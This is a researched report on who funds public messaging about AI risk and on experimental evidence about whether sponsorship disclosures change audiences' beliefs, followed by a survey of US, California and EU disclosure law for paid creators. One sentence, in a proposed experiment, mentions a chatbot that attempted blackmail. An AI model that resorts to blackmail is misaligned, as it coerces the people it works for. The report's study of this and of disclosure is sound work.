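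Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who has worked with Tarbell's fellows, gives a much more favorable account. He wrote on Manifund that they read the papers, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than most journalists he had dealt with. He was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, so he isn't a neutral judge either.

The critics' description of the donors has changed. In 2025, the Washington Examiner presented them as wealthy skeptics of AI with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. By September 2026, the same newspaper was presenting such backers as friends of an AI company, in Crozier's (2026) *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Both descriptions fit Moskovitz, who signed the 2023 extinction statement and invested in Anthropic, so a reader who learns his name still can't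 tell which interest, if either, guides his giving.

A dispute in November 2026 concerned an individual writer's funding. *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助，刊文未披露资金关系引独立性争议* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed a report by the American site ZeroHedge about Jasmine Sun, whom the *New York Times* had just hired to write about AI. Earlier that year, she had received $50,000 as a reporter in residence at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization that bought Anthropic shares for $1.5 million in 2024. Those shares were worth more than $55 million when Anthropic's stock began trading. On the day Anthropic set its share price, the *Times* published her article about what the company's employees believe, without mentioning the grant.

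There is no direct evidence that any investor influenced the article, and Omidyar Network says its residents have full editorial freedom. The grant had also ended, so nobody could threaten to withdraw it. Still, a reader deciding how far to trust an article about Anthropic would probably want to know that one of the company's shareholders had recently funded the writer.

Tarbell had also funded Sun. Crosson replied that the grant had paid for a different article, an August piece on data centers, which disclosed it. Tarbell's rule had therefore led to disclosure, but only in that article. The same problem arises with creators whose fellowships support them rather than a particular video.

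Tarbell also publishes a newsletter, Transformer. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as the main funder and says the newsletter will disclose the relationship whenever it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one. On November 9, the newsletter's editor called on Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, to resign. The policy did not require a disclosure in that article because Nvidia is not a funder, although Coefficient Giving's money comes from an early investor in another AI company.

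### AI companies' money in newsrooms

AI companies support journalism on a similar scale. Tofel, a former ProPublica executive, puts OpenAI's cash gifts to US newsrooms over the last few years at $25 million in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026), almost as much as Tarbell has received from all its donors. OpenAI gave much of it through the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute. Axios reported in *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) that the company would give the American Journalism Project another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits for OpenAI products.

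Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) reported that OpenAI would pay for new Axios newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. The head of Axios had earlier complained about the "welfare-state mentality" of media companies that begged OpenAI and Google for money.

Much of this money helps newsrooms use AI rather than cover it, so it affects what people read about AI less directly than a Tarbell salary does. For example, OpenAI's *Supporting journalism from classrooms to newsrooms* describes grants that let local news organizations hire AI engineers. But an editor who depends on such money may decide not to pursue a story, which would be very hard to detect because there would be no article to review. Tofel has seen editors resist funders many times and trusts them to do it again, but he warns that bigger gifts make it more tempting "not to bite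 the hand".

Many publishers also sell their articles to AI companies. By January 2025, Nieman Lab counted 19 publishers and news organizations with ties to OpenAI, including the Associated Press, *The Atlantic* and *Le Monde*. Semafor's *Inside the tug of war between AI and news publishers* reported that licensing deals made it difficult for many members of a publishers' trade group to sue OpenAI over its use of their work. Such deals might also make publishers reluctant to offend the company in print, though a critical article puts a contract at much less risk than a lawsuit does.

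Publishers without deals can also have a conflict of interest. Columbia Journalism Review's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025) reported that nine regional publishers had just sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying their work. A newspaper seeking damages from an AI company has a financial reason to think badly of it. Columbia University's Tow Center lists both deals and lawsuits in a public tracker, but few people who read an article about OpenAI will check it.

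### Company and philanthropic money in research

University researchers depend on some of the same companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of those whose funding they could determine had received money from large technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla compared this funding with the tobacco industry's support for academics, which helped the industry find sympathetic experts and improve its image.

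Their count measures how common the money is, but not whether it changed anyone's conclusions. The best evidence on that comes from medicine. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, pooled studies comparing company-sponsored trials of drugs and devices with other trials. Sponsored trials were 34% more likely to reach conclusions that favored the product. If 50% of the other trials did so, about 67% of the sponsored ones would.

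The sponsored trials did not look worse on standard checks of their methods. The difference may come from choices that those checks miss, such as which treatment to compare a drug with or which results to publish. A reader who examines the methods of a single paper would be unlikely to notice these choices.

It is unclear how well this carries over to AI, because a drug trial has a product, an outcome and a sponsor who wants a particular answer, and much AI research has none of these. Nobody seems to have run an equally good test on AI research. Such a test would need many papers on the same question, such as whether a safety method works, and people to classify their conclusions without knowing who funded each paper.

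Even then, a correlation might only mean that funders chose researchers who already agreed with them. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one would help separate that kind of selection from an effect of the money.

Philanthropists concerned about catastrophic risk pay for a good deal of AI safety research, and companies pay for some too. In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for outside research on controlling superhuman AI. The company has an interest in research finding that the problem is solvable. A philanthropist who funds research because AI seems dangerous may have an interest in research finding that the danger is serious, since evidence that it is small would weaken the case for the program.

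AI Impacts used a grant from Open Philanthropy to run the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 5%. The foundation helped decide that researchers would be asked for a probability, though it could not choose their answers. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open-ended question, existential risk looked like a much smaller concern. A funder who knows roughly what results each kind of question will produce can therefore influence public debate by choosing which kind to fund.

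### One policy, several percentages

The choice of question matters even more in opinion polls, because people often form an answer on the spot. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) advocates government action on AI risks and publishes polls on the subject. In June 2026, it asked 1,007 likely voters about a "formal review process" that the government would apply to the most advanced AI models before wide release. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported that 68% supported it.

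In an April 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, 58% of Americans agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI, according to Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues' *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The university has no position on AI policy, although the researchers called the public "justifiably nervous".

Wording could explain part of this ten-point difference. The university's question used the word "strictly," which sounds severe, and covered all AI, including the chatbot a respondent might use at work. AIPI's question referred to a "formal review process," which sounds like routine paperwork, and applied it only to the most advanced models. The polls were also 14 months apart, and AIPI interviewed likely voters while the university surveyed the general public.

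*Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reports AIPI's other results from June. These give a cleaner comparison because they appear to come from the same 1,007 people.

| Poll | Policy | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Amherst, April 2025 | Strict government regulation of AI | 66% | 54% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Government "formal review process" before wide release | 76% | 64% |
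| AIPI, June 2026 | Mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Regulatory guardrails | 82% | 77% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | A guaranteed "off" switch | 88% | 83% |

A government review and mandatory safety tests are similar policies, but Republicans were eight points more favorable to the tests than to the review, and Democrats were four points less favorable. The party gap was therefore 12 points on the review and zero on the tests. This may be partly because people can picture someone other than the government running a test. An advocate could accurately quote the result on tests to show agreement between the parties, or the result on the review to show a split. The poll's 4.2-point margin of error doesn't account for this difference between the questions, because it covers only chance differences in who took part.

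None of this shows that AIPI exaggerated support. Quinnipiac University's September question about independent safety standards drew 86% support, compared with 68% for a review in AIPI's poll. The Politico Poll's question about falling behind other countries split Americans. Fair questions about AI rules produce such a wide range of answers that a sponsor can get a helpful number without asking a dishonest question.

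### Why the disclosure stays behind

A USA TODAY reporter wrote up AIPI's 68% figure, a Reuters service distributed the article, and the Miami Herald published it. The article mentioned that AIPI was based in Washington, but not that it campaigns for government action on AI. Cawley's Tech.co article, published the same day, didn't mention this either.

Neither outlet had an obvious conflict of interest to declare, since disclosure rules in journalism mostly concern a newsroom's own funding and nothing suggests that AIPI had paid either of them. A reporter who quotes the 5% from the 2023 survey has no obvious conflict either. The grant appears on the foundation's website, but the reporter has received no money and may never have seen the grant. Each time someone shortens the story, they keep the percentage because it is the news, and they can easily cut who asked the question and who paid.

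Funding disclosures in journalism often name only an intermediary. A local newspaper might truthfully credit the Lenfest Institute for an AI project without telling its readers that the money came from OpenAI. Tofel thinks newsrooms that build AI tools with such money should name the original source. A reader who sees Tarbell's name under an article has to visit another website to learn about Coefficient Giving, and look further to find its founder's investment in Anthropic.

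Even people who look up this funding can find the wrong figure. 凤凰网, citing Fox News, reported that Coefficient Giving had given Tarbell more than $4.7 million. Manifund lists $23.1 million, nearly five times as much. The lower figure is probably out of date, but news reports were still using it in late November.

Tofel, by contrast, introduced the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute and said in the same sentence that both are occasional consulting clients of his, so readers learn of the connection without having to visit another page.

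## Experiments on what disclosure does to an audience

Most disclosures are easier to miss than Tofel's. Before a disclosure can protect people, they have to notice it, understand that somebody paid for the message, see why the payer wants them to believe it, and then adjust their belief. Researchers have tested all four steps, mostly with product advertisements, and found that people often fail at each.

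### Noticing and understanding a label

Native advertising imitates a publication's own articles and usually carries a small label. The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two experiments in which Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tested how many readers recognize it. In the first, 242 people read an ordinary article and an advertisement that quoted an executive of an invented company. The researchers tried four label wordings in three positions. Only 17 people, or 7%, identified the advertisement as advertising.

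Readers were seven times more likely to recognize the advertisement if its label used the word "advertising" or "sponsored" than if it used "brand voice" or "presented by". That ratio is based on only 17 people who recognized it. If half the readers saw each kind of wording, about 15 of the 17 had a clear label and two had a vague one. Recognition would then be roughly 12% with clear wording and 2% with vague wording, so most readers missed the advertisement even when it was clearly labeled.

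The second experiment tracked readers' eye movements. When the label was at the top of the page, 40% of readers looked at it, compared with 90% when it was in the middle and 60% when it was at the bottom. Yet only 17% of all readers recognized the advertisement as one. If the three groups were the same size, about 63% of readers looked at a label, so at least seven in ten of those who looked still didn't recognize the advertisement. Some may have looked at the label without reading it, but most of the readers who missed the advertisement seem to have looked at the label.

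The usual disclosure labels are unclear. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017) note that many people who notice the word "sponsored" do not understand that it means paid advertising. Boerman and Van Reijmersdal reviewed 21 studies in *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* and concluded that few people notice disclosures, but that those who do start to treat the content as an attempt to persuade them.

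This is discouraging for the disclosures that AI safety groups and the creators they work with have used. SciShow's phrase "produced in partnership with the Future of Life Institute" is closer to "presented by" than to "advertising". It appeared in the video's description, which viewers don't need to open to watch the whole episode.

If few readers recognize an advertisement, their skepticism does little to protect the audience as a whole, even if they ignore the advertisement completely. Suppose an article raises belief in a claim by 10 points among readers who don't recognize it as an advertisement. If 17% of readers recognize it and ignore it, the average reader's belief still rises by 8.3 points.

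### What labels do to trust

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled 57 data sets that compared people who saw sponsored content with a disclosure to people who saw the same content without one. The last column below converts the correlations into a rough probability, where 50% means that disclosure made no difference.

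| What researchers measured | Correlation with disclosure | Chance that a random person who saw the disclosure scores higher than one who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the content as advertising | 0.26 | 65% |
| Understanding that it aims to persuade | 0.26 | 65% |
| Resistance, such as skepticism | 0.11 | 56% |
| Trust in the source or message | −0.13 | 43% |
| Opinion of the brand | −0.11 | 44% |
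| Intention to buy, or similar | −0.02 (not significant) | 49% |

Labels clearly affect whether people recognize advertising, slightly affect whether they trust it, and barely affect what they plan to do. MediaCat's *Study: Disclosure doesn't damage social media ads* reports that a 2025 meta-analysis found no significant direct effect of disclosure on marketing outcomes. The two results differ only slightly, because Eisend and colleagues had already found that the harm to brands' images was shrinking over the years.

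Eisend and colleagues also separated recognizing an advertisement from understanding that somebody is trying to persuade you. Recognition improved people's memory of the brand but hardly changed their opinion of it. People who understood the attempt to persuade them thought worse of the brand. Labels that mentioned this intent raised understanding about twice as much as other labels, although only six of the 63 estimates came from labels that mentioned it. A label that says only "paid for by ControlAI" might therefore raise understanding less than one that adds that ControlAI wants limits on AI.

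Readers' reactions also depend on the kind of payment disclosed. In *Effects of Different Sponsorship Disclosure Message Types on Consumers' Trust and Attitudes*, readers found product reviews equally acceptable whether the reviewer disclosed receiving a free product or disclosed nothing. They trusted the reviewer less after learning of a payment or a sales commission, and a commission also lowered their opinion of the brand. This is sensible, since a reviewer on commission earns more by persuading more people. Influencers in the Urban Legend network seem to have had a similar incentive, but a plain "ad" label would not have told followers that they were paid per click.

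Speakers have a reason to disclose early. In the studies that Eisend and colleagues pooled, disclosures that came after the content had a correlation of −0.42 with trust, compared with −0.01 for other disclosures. People may feel deceived when they learn about a payment late. The two figures come from different studies, which may have differed in other ways, but they suggest that a creator loses much more trust when a journalist reveals a sponsor than when the creator names the sponsor first. The incentive to disclose is weak if nobody is likely to find out about the sponsor.

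Labels also did almost nothing to help children and adolescents recognize advertising, though this finding rests on only ten estimates. It matters for campaigns on platforms such as TikTok, where much of the audience is young.

### Recognizing an advertisement and believing it anyway

A 2025 experiment by Michelle Amazeen and colleagues, which Gold described for Boston University, tested whether people believed a sponsor's claim. More than a thousand people saw a real ExxonMobil advertisement in a mock social media feed. The ad had run on the *New York Times* website and looked like an article about the company's work on biofuels from algae. It left out that the company's goal for these fuels equaled 0.2% of its refining capacity.

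Some participants saw the line "Paid Post by ExxonMobil" with the advertisement, which more than doubled their chance of recognizing it as an advertisement. But they were just as likely as the others to agree that companies like ExxonMobil were investing heavily in becoming more environmentally friendly. The line identified a sponsor with an obvious motive, but no label of this kind would give participants the missing fact about refining capacity.

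A general warning worked better. Some participants first saw an invented post in which António Guterres, the head of the United Nations, told people to be wary of misinformation online. They were less likely to accept the advertisement's misleading claims. Such a warning might also make people reject accurate messages. This experiment could not measure that risk because its advertisement was misleading, so any drop in agreement was an improvement.

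An experiment on AI authorship had a similar result. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, others saw one crediting a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages changed people's views by an average of 9.7 percentage points, and the AI label did not reduce this effect.

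The label concerned who wrote the message, not who paid for it, so this is only indirect evidence about sponsorship. People can also judge an argument about paying student-athletes by their own sense of what is fair, but they have much less to go on when they hear an estimate of the chance of human extinction.

### Naming the donors behind political advertisements

Voters usually know that a campaign advertisement is an advertisement, so political experiments can directly test whether it matters who paid for it. Dowling and Wichowsky (2013), in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, showed people an attack advertisement from an unknown group and varied the amount and form of information they received about the interests behind the group. People who saw information about the donors supported the attacked candidate more than people who did not.

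In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) used an invented campaign advertisement. They varied whether it came from a candidate or an unknown group, whether the group relied on small or large donors, and whether people learned about the donors from a news report or from the advertisement itself. Without donor information, the unknown group's advertisement was more effective than the candidate's. Once people knew about the donors, the two were equally effective.

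Voters know that a candidate wants to win, but a group they have never heard of might be neutral. Donor information seems to have removed only the advantage of appearing neutral, since the group's attack still worked as well as one from the candidate. People apparently trusted a group funded by many ordinary citizens no more than one funded by a few rich people, so an AI group may not gain trust by pointing to its small donors.

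Both experiments showed participants the information directly. The AI super PACs named their donors only in federal filings, so their disclosures probably had much less effect than the experiments would suggest. The networks' nonprofits do not have to name their donors at all. However, according to *Examining the effect of disclaimer options on the effectiveness of group advertising*, earlier research suggests that a group's advertising also becomes less effective when voters learn that it does not disclose its donors.

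### Sponsors with harmless names

An accurate, prominent disclosure can still tell people almost nothing if the sponsor has an appealing name. In *Reading the Fine Print?*, Lesenyie varied the disclosures in advertisements about ballot measures. The most common kind of disclosure let unknown groups pass as credible. When the disclosure named an interest that people distrusted, many of them rejected the argument.

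Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, studied how people react when a front group is exposed after they have read its message. They recruited 204 students who favored government action on wetlands, drug prices or litter. The students read a press release from a real industry-backed group that opposed such action, such as the National Wetlands Coalition or Citizens for Better Medicare. A week later, they read a news story that revealed what the group stood for and named one of its corporate sponsors. Ratings below are on seven-point scales.

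| Average rating | Before | After the press release | After the news story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for government action | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Credibility of the group | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Credibility of the corporate sponsor | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |

The press release slightly weakened support for government action, and the news story restored most of the lost support. The group and its sponsor also ended up less credible than they were at the start.

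The experiment probably overstates how much the press release persuaded people. Pfau and colleagues chose students who already favored government action, and people chosen for high scores tend to score a little lower the next time anyway. Every group of students read the press release, so there is no control group to compare the drop with. The recovery is harder to dismiss, but it followed a news story of about 450 words, far more than fits on a label.

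Warning students in advance also helped somewhat. Support fell by 0.17 points among those who had read a general warning about front groups, compared with 0.38 among those who had read an unrelated editorial. The researchers attributed the warning to an invented group, "Citizens for Corporate Responsibility", whose name was similar to those the warning described.

The names of several AI groups raise the same problem. A label reading "paid for by Alliance for a Better Future" or "paid for by Public First" would be accurate, but readers could not tell from it that the first group opposed heavy regulation of AI and the second wanted stronger safeguards.

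Exposing a hidden sponsor can hurt groups that did nothing wrong. In the two survey experiments in *Poisoning the Well*, people learned that a local advocacy organization was a front for a company or a think tank. The results suggest that such revelations harm trust in advocacy groups in general. Exposing a front group on either side of the AI risk debate could therefore make people less willing to listen to honest campaigners.

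Amazeen and Muddiman, in *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?*, found that native advertising lowered the credibility of both established news organizations and online-only publishers, and did more damage to attitudes toward the online-only publishers. Wojdynski and Evans found that people who recognized an advertisement generally thought worse of those involved. A website that sells unlabeled or vaguely labeled articles therefore risks its own reputation as well as the sponsor's.

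### When disclosure makes the speaker more biased

The experiments described above kept the message the same and changed only what the audience knew. In practice, the speaker also knows about the disclosure and may behave differently because of it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that this change in behavior can leave the audience worse off.

In a set of experiments, advisers helped other people estimate a number, such as the value of the coins in a jar. The advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the other person guessed too high. Advisers who had to disclose this conflict gave more inflated advice than those who did not. Recipients discounted the advice, but not enough.

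In a hypothetical example, a jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $24 and the listener accepts it, so the guess is $4 too high. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $30 and the listener takes off $3, so the guess is $7 too high. The listener would have to take off more than $6 for disclosure to make the guess more accurate.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may feel freer to do so once the listener "has been warned", an effect psychologists call moral licensing. They may also expect the listener to discount their advice, and exaggerate to make up for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested both explanations in follow-up studies.

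People stay influenced by a number even after a clear warning that it was random. Patients can also feel pressure to follow a doctor's advice after the doctor discloses a conflict of interest, because refusing would look like accusing the doctor of bias. That pressure weakens when people can leave quietly, so it probably matters much less to someone watching a video alone.

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias. Koch and Schmidt found this when advisers could build a reputation and listeners learned how good the advice had been. Church and Kuang found it when listeners could punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Advisers knew that the true value lay within a narrow range, and many suggested a number outside it. In the original experiments, the range was wide enough that an inflated number could have been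 an honest mistake. This distinction is useful, although Cain is defending his own earlier work.

Predictions about AI resemble the original experiments much more closely. Experts disagree so widely about the chance of catastrophe that a paid speaker can give almost any figure and no one can call it a lie. But creators also make checkable claims, such as what a study found or which party sponsored a bill. Disclosure should work better for these, because a viewer who knows about the payment has a reason to check, and a creator who gets caught has something to lose.

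Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Creators compete for viewers, but viewers who can't tell which creator is right about AI will choose on other grounds, such as who is more entertaining, so this competition does little to reward accuracy.

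It is also unclear how often sponsored creators would exaggerate in this way. The advisers earned more for every dollar they added to the other person's guess, so the result is more reason to worry about influencers paid per click than about creators paid a flat fee.

### Trust gained by being open

Disclosure might also increase trust, because a creator who admits to being paid seems honest. A trade body and a spokesperson for the influencer marketing firm HypeAuditor told MediaCat that viewers see disclosure as a sign of credibility, particularly from creators with large followings. Both have an interest in saying so. The 2025 meta-analysis that MediaCat cites considered this idea but found no significant overall effect.

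In Eisend and colleagues' meta-analysis, labels that used the word "advertising" did not reduce trust, while other labels did. Only six of the 82 estimates came from labels with that word, so the difference could be due to chance. If the finding holds, creators lose no trust by using the clearest word.

Audiences may be wrong to give this extra trust, though. Disclosing a payment is some evidence that a creator is honest in general, but it doesn't make the sponsor's claim more likely to be true. A listener who treats a paid source as independent because it disclosed the payment will be misled just as much as if the payment had stayed secret.

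Sometimes the extra trust is deserved. If a creator had doubts like Hank Green's and shared them in the sponsored video itself, viewers would learn something that a typical paid endorser would leave out.

### Remembering the message and forgetting who paid

People can also notice and understand a disclosure, discount the message, and later forget the disclosure. If they still remember the message, it may become more persuasive over time. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect.

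Suppose a video would raise viewers' belief in a claim by 10 points, but a label reduces that rise to 4. A month later, the video's own effect has faded to 8 points, but viewers have mostly forgotten the label, which now takes off only 1 point, so their belief is 7 points higher than before the video. Researchers who measured belief only on the first day would have concluded that the label removed more than half of the video's effect.

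This happens only if people forget the label much faster than the message. If they forget both at the same rate, the label keeps reducing the message's effect by the same proportion, even as that effect shrinks. In *How the Impact of Social-Media Influencer Disclosures Changes Over Time*, Evans, Balaban and colleagues treated influencers' disclosures as reasons to discount a message, in an online experiment that also varied how much of the advertising people saw. They conclude that both the disclosures and the amount of exposure can affect people's attitudes and intention to buy. This is evidence about products, and people usually buy a product much sooner after seeing an advertisement than they vote after seeing a video about AI.

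Viewers may remember a label longer if it names the sponsor. Eisend and colleagues found that disclosure helped people remember a brand only when the disclosure named it. But a viewer might remember the name ControlAI and forget that it paid for the video. Some may even come to think that SciShow recommended the group.

Creators who talk about AI every week could repeat the disclosure every week, which would give viewers less time to forget it.

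### How far the results apply to AI risk

The findings on whether people notice and understand labels probably apply fairly well to articles about AI, because both depend mainly on where the label is and how clearly it is worded. A person who overlooks a label on an article about energy will probably overlook the same label on an article about AI. Eisend and colleagues also found no difference between online and offline media.

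The findings on motives may not apply as well to sponsored content about AI risk. Viewers know why a shampoo company pays a creator. An AI safety group has nothing to sell, so viewers who learn that it paid for a video may see this as public-spirited, or not think about its motives at all. Some commercial motives are also hard to see. A reader would need to know something about export rules to work out why a chip company paid for an article about China. The experiments on political donors are a better guide, because they tested groups whose aims people did not already know. But they measured support for a candidate, not belief in a factual claim.

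People who buy bad shampoo soon find out and can stop believing the advertisement, but those who accept an exaggerated claim about AI and extinction, or a false reassurance, may never learn that it was wrong. A small effect of advertising on their beliefs could therefore last much longer and do more harm.

In the ExxonMobil experiment, the label did not change whether participants agreed with the advertisement's claim, even though they could not inspect the company's research. This is evidence against the idea that people pay more attention to who is making a claim when they can't test it, which would make labels matter more for AI risk than for shampoo. However, the experiment used only one advertisement, and Chmel and colleagues' experiment with political creators did not vary disclosure.

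Most of these experiments also can't show whether disclosure makes people's beliefs more accurate. They measure whether people trust a message less, which is clearly good when the message is a misleading advertisement. But sponsored messages about AI risk may be true, false or somewhere in between. A label should matter less to a creator's longtime subscribers than to people who saw the video only because a sponsor promoted it, so if both groups respond to it the same way, at least one is making a mistake.

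A better experiment would use accurate and exaggerated versions of the same video, such as one that correctly describes a chatbot's attempt at blackmail and one that calls it murder. Suppose that, without a sponsorship label, 60% of viewers believe the accurate version and 50% believe the exaggerated one. If a label lowers these figures to 50% and 40%, it has made viewers more skeptical but no better at telling the two apart. If it lowers them to 58% and 30%, it has helped viewers recognize the exaggeration. Researchers could ask the same viewers again a month later, when many would have forgotten who paid for the video.

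## What the law and platforms require paid communicators to disclose

A label can help viewers only if somebody adds it, and American law mostly doesn't require one on paid messages about AI risk.

Suppose a nonprofit pays an American creator $5,000 for a video that tells viewers either that AI is a grave danger or that it isn't. Neither version names a candidate, ballot measure, bill or product. The creator posts it for their usual audience, and the nonprofit buys no advertising to spread it.

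| Rules | Must viewers learn of the payment? | What could change the answer | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US endorsement guides | Probably not | The video promotes a product, a company or perhaps the AI industry | Federal Trade Commission |
| US election rules | No | A campaign pays a platform to show the video to more people | Federal Election Commission |
| California's law on paid posts | No | A campaign committee pays, and the video takes a side on a candidate or ballot measure | Fair Political Practices Commission |
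| EU political advertising regulation | Probably not | The video tries to influence a vote or a law | National authorities |
| Platform rules | Yes on YouTube, probably on Instagram and TikTok, unclear on X | The platform treats the video as political and bans it | Each platform |

### Where commercial advertising law stops

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, publishes endorsement guides that explain when people who recommend a product must reveal a connection to the seller. The guides don't have the force of law, but the FTC acts against violators under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices, and can seek orders requiring them to refund consumers. It can also seek large civil penalties from those who have already received a formal notice about endorsements.

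The FTC's endorsement guides (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025) call for disclosure when a connection between an endorser and an advertiser would help people decide how much weight to give the endorsement and they don't already know about it. In the guides' examples, a film star who praises a food in a television commercial need not mention a million-dollar fee, because viewers expect one. But an advertiser that cites outside research it funded should disclose the funding in the advertisement, even if the researchers controlled the study. The guides place no such duty on advocacy groups in the AI debate when they quote polls and studies they paid for.

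These standards would suit the AI video well, but the FTC applies them to commercial speech, and a nonprofit that warns about extinction is not selling anything. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) notes that the FTC's guidance covers a creator who promotes toothpaste but not one in a political partnership.

The FTC might treat the reassuring version of the video differently. The guides define "product" broadly enough to include a whole industry, so a paid message that AI is safe comes closer to an endorsement than a paid message that it is dangerous. The nearest precedent is from November 2023, when the FTC sent warning letters to two trade associations and a dozen health influencers. The influencers had posted about the safety of the sweetener aspartame or about eating sugar, so their subject was an ingredient,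 not a particular brand.

Some of those posts carried "#ad", "#sponsored" or the platform's own label. According to the law firm Finnegan, the FTC still objected that the hashtags came many lines into the captions, the platforms' labels were too easy to miss, and the posts did not make the connection to the trade associations clear enough.

A trade association that paid creators to call chatbots safe for children could therefore expect a similar letter. A claim that AI won't wipe out humanity has much less to do with anything consumers buy, and the FTC would probably face a free speech challenge if it treated the claim as advertising. The FTC also has little power over genuine charities, though it can act against trade associations that serve their members' business interests and against creators who work for profit. If it pursued the paid AI video, it might be able to act only against the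 creator, not the nonprofit that paid.

Nobody has tested how the Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides apply to AI advocacy. The 2023 revision, *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (Federal Register), added a statement that the guides' examples do not address every issue their facts might raise, so the lack of an example about AI advocacy doesn't settle the matter. But because the law is meant to protect buyers, it could easily end up requiring more disclosure from people who praise AI than from people who warn about it.

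### Paying the creator and paying the platform

The FEC considered the problem of paid influencers before the 2024 election. According to The Nightly's *The new dark money*, the FEC decided that campaigns must disclose when they pay a social media company to show an influencer's post to more people, but influencers do not have to disclose that a politician or super PAC paid for the post. If a campaign pays a creator $10,000 for a video and then pays Instagram $100 to promote it, only the $100 triggers a disclosure.

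Sean Cooksey, the commission's Republican chair at the time, argued that regulating influencers was impractical and that the Constitution protects political speech more strongly than commercial speech. The second argument would make a ban hard to defend, but it is weaker against labels, because campaigns already have to label their television advertisements, which are also political speech.

The AI video would be outside these rules anyway because it isn't about an election. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* describes a very similar offer from June 2026. A marketing agency asked Kendall Boyle, a TikTok creator in Michigan, to make videos about how rising costs affected people there. The money came from Majority Forward, a dark-money group linked to a Democratic super PAC. The agency told her by email that "disclosure is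 not required" and that the videos would not mention the group. Majority Forward said it had fully followed the FEC's rules, and it probably had.

Payments for posts about legislation can also stay secret. Hours before the House voted on Trump's tax and spending bill in summer 2025, the right-wing influencer Dominick McGee attacked Barack Obama on X for opposing it. The post drew 1.3 million views. According to the Miami Herald, followers couldn't learn that somebody had paid for the post until January 2026, when McGee launched a website that listed it among his "successful ad examples" next to his prices. Much of the money for such posts comes from nonprofits that don't have to report the spending.

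Federal rules are unlikely to change soon. By August 2026, the FEC had lacked a quorum for more than a year, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Q&A*, an interview with California's campaign finance regulator. Representative Mark Takano introduced a disclosure bill in June, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced another in July. Schiff's bill had not received a vote by early August. Takano's bill covers people paid by a candidate or political committee, so the AI video could still run without a label if a nonprofit paid for it.

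### California and the Steyer investigation

Only a few states have their own disclosure rules. AP's *California may fine content creators who don't disclose they were paid* counts two, California and Texas, while The Philadelphia Inquirer counts four. None of these rules applies to federal races.

*Legislative Update* (Nakano, 2026), a memo to California's Fair Political Practices Commission, describes the state's 2023 rule on paid political posts. When a campaign committee pays someone to post for or against a candidate or ballot measure, the post must include a statement that the committee paid for it. The committee must tell the creator about this requirement.

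Before California's 2026 primary for governor, the creator Shaka Smith told his more than 700,000 Instagram followers why he supported Tom Steyer, a Democratic billionaire. One reason was that AI should not replace artists. Smith opened the video by calling it an ad, and he named Steyer's campaign as the payer in the caption. If a nonprofit had paid him to say the same thing about artists without mentioning Steyer, California law would not have required a disclosure.

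Other creators who took Steyer's money were less open. Two California influencers compiled a 24-page report on posts that lacked disclosures, according to Net Influencer's *California Gubernatorial Candidate Tom Steyer Faces Complaint Over Undisclosed Influencer Payments*. A third creator, Maggie Reed, complained that the campaign had hired her for $5,000 without telling her about the disclosure rule. The campaign told Monterey County Weekly (2026) that the first complaint was baseless. It said its contracts with outside content firms required disclosure and that it did not review posts in advance.

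Linzer and colleagues report that the state commission investigated and closed the case without fines. The commission could not have fined the creators even if they had left out disclaimers. The law at the time only let it ask a court to order a creator to add one, which could take months. Adam Silver, the commission's chair, told Campaigns & Elections that it had power over committees only when they failed to notify creators of the rule. A campaign that had put the rule in its contracts therefore had a good defense, even if the creators ignored it.

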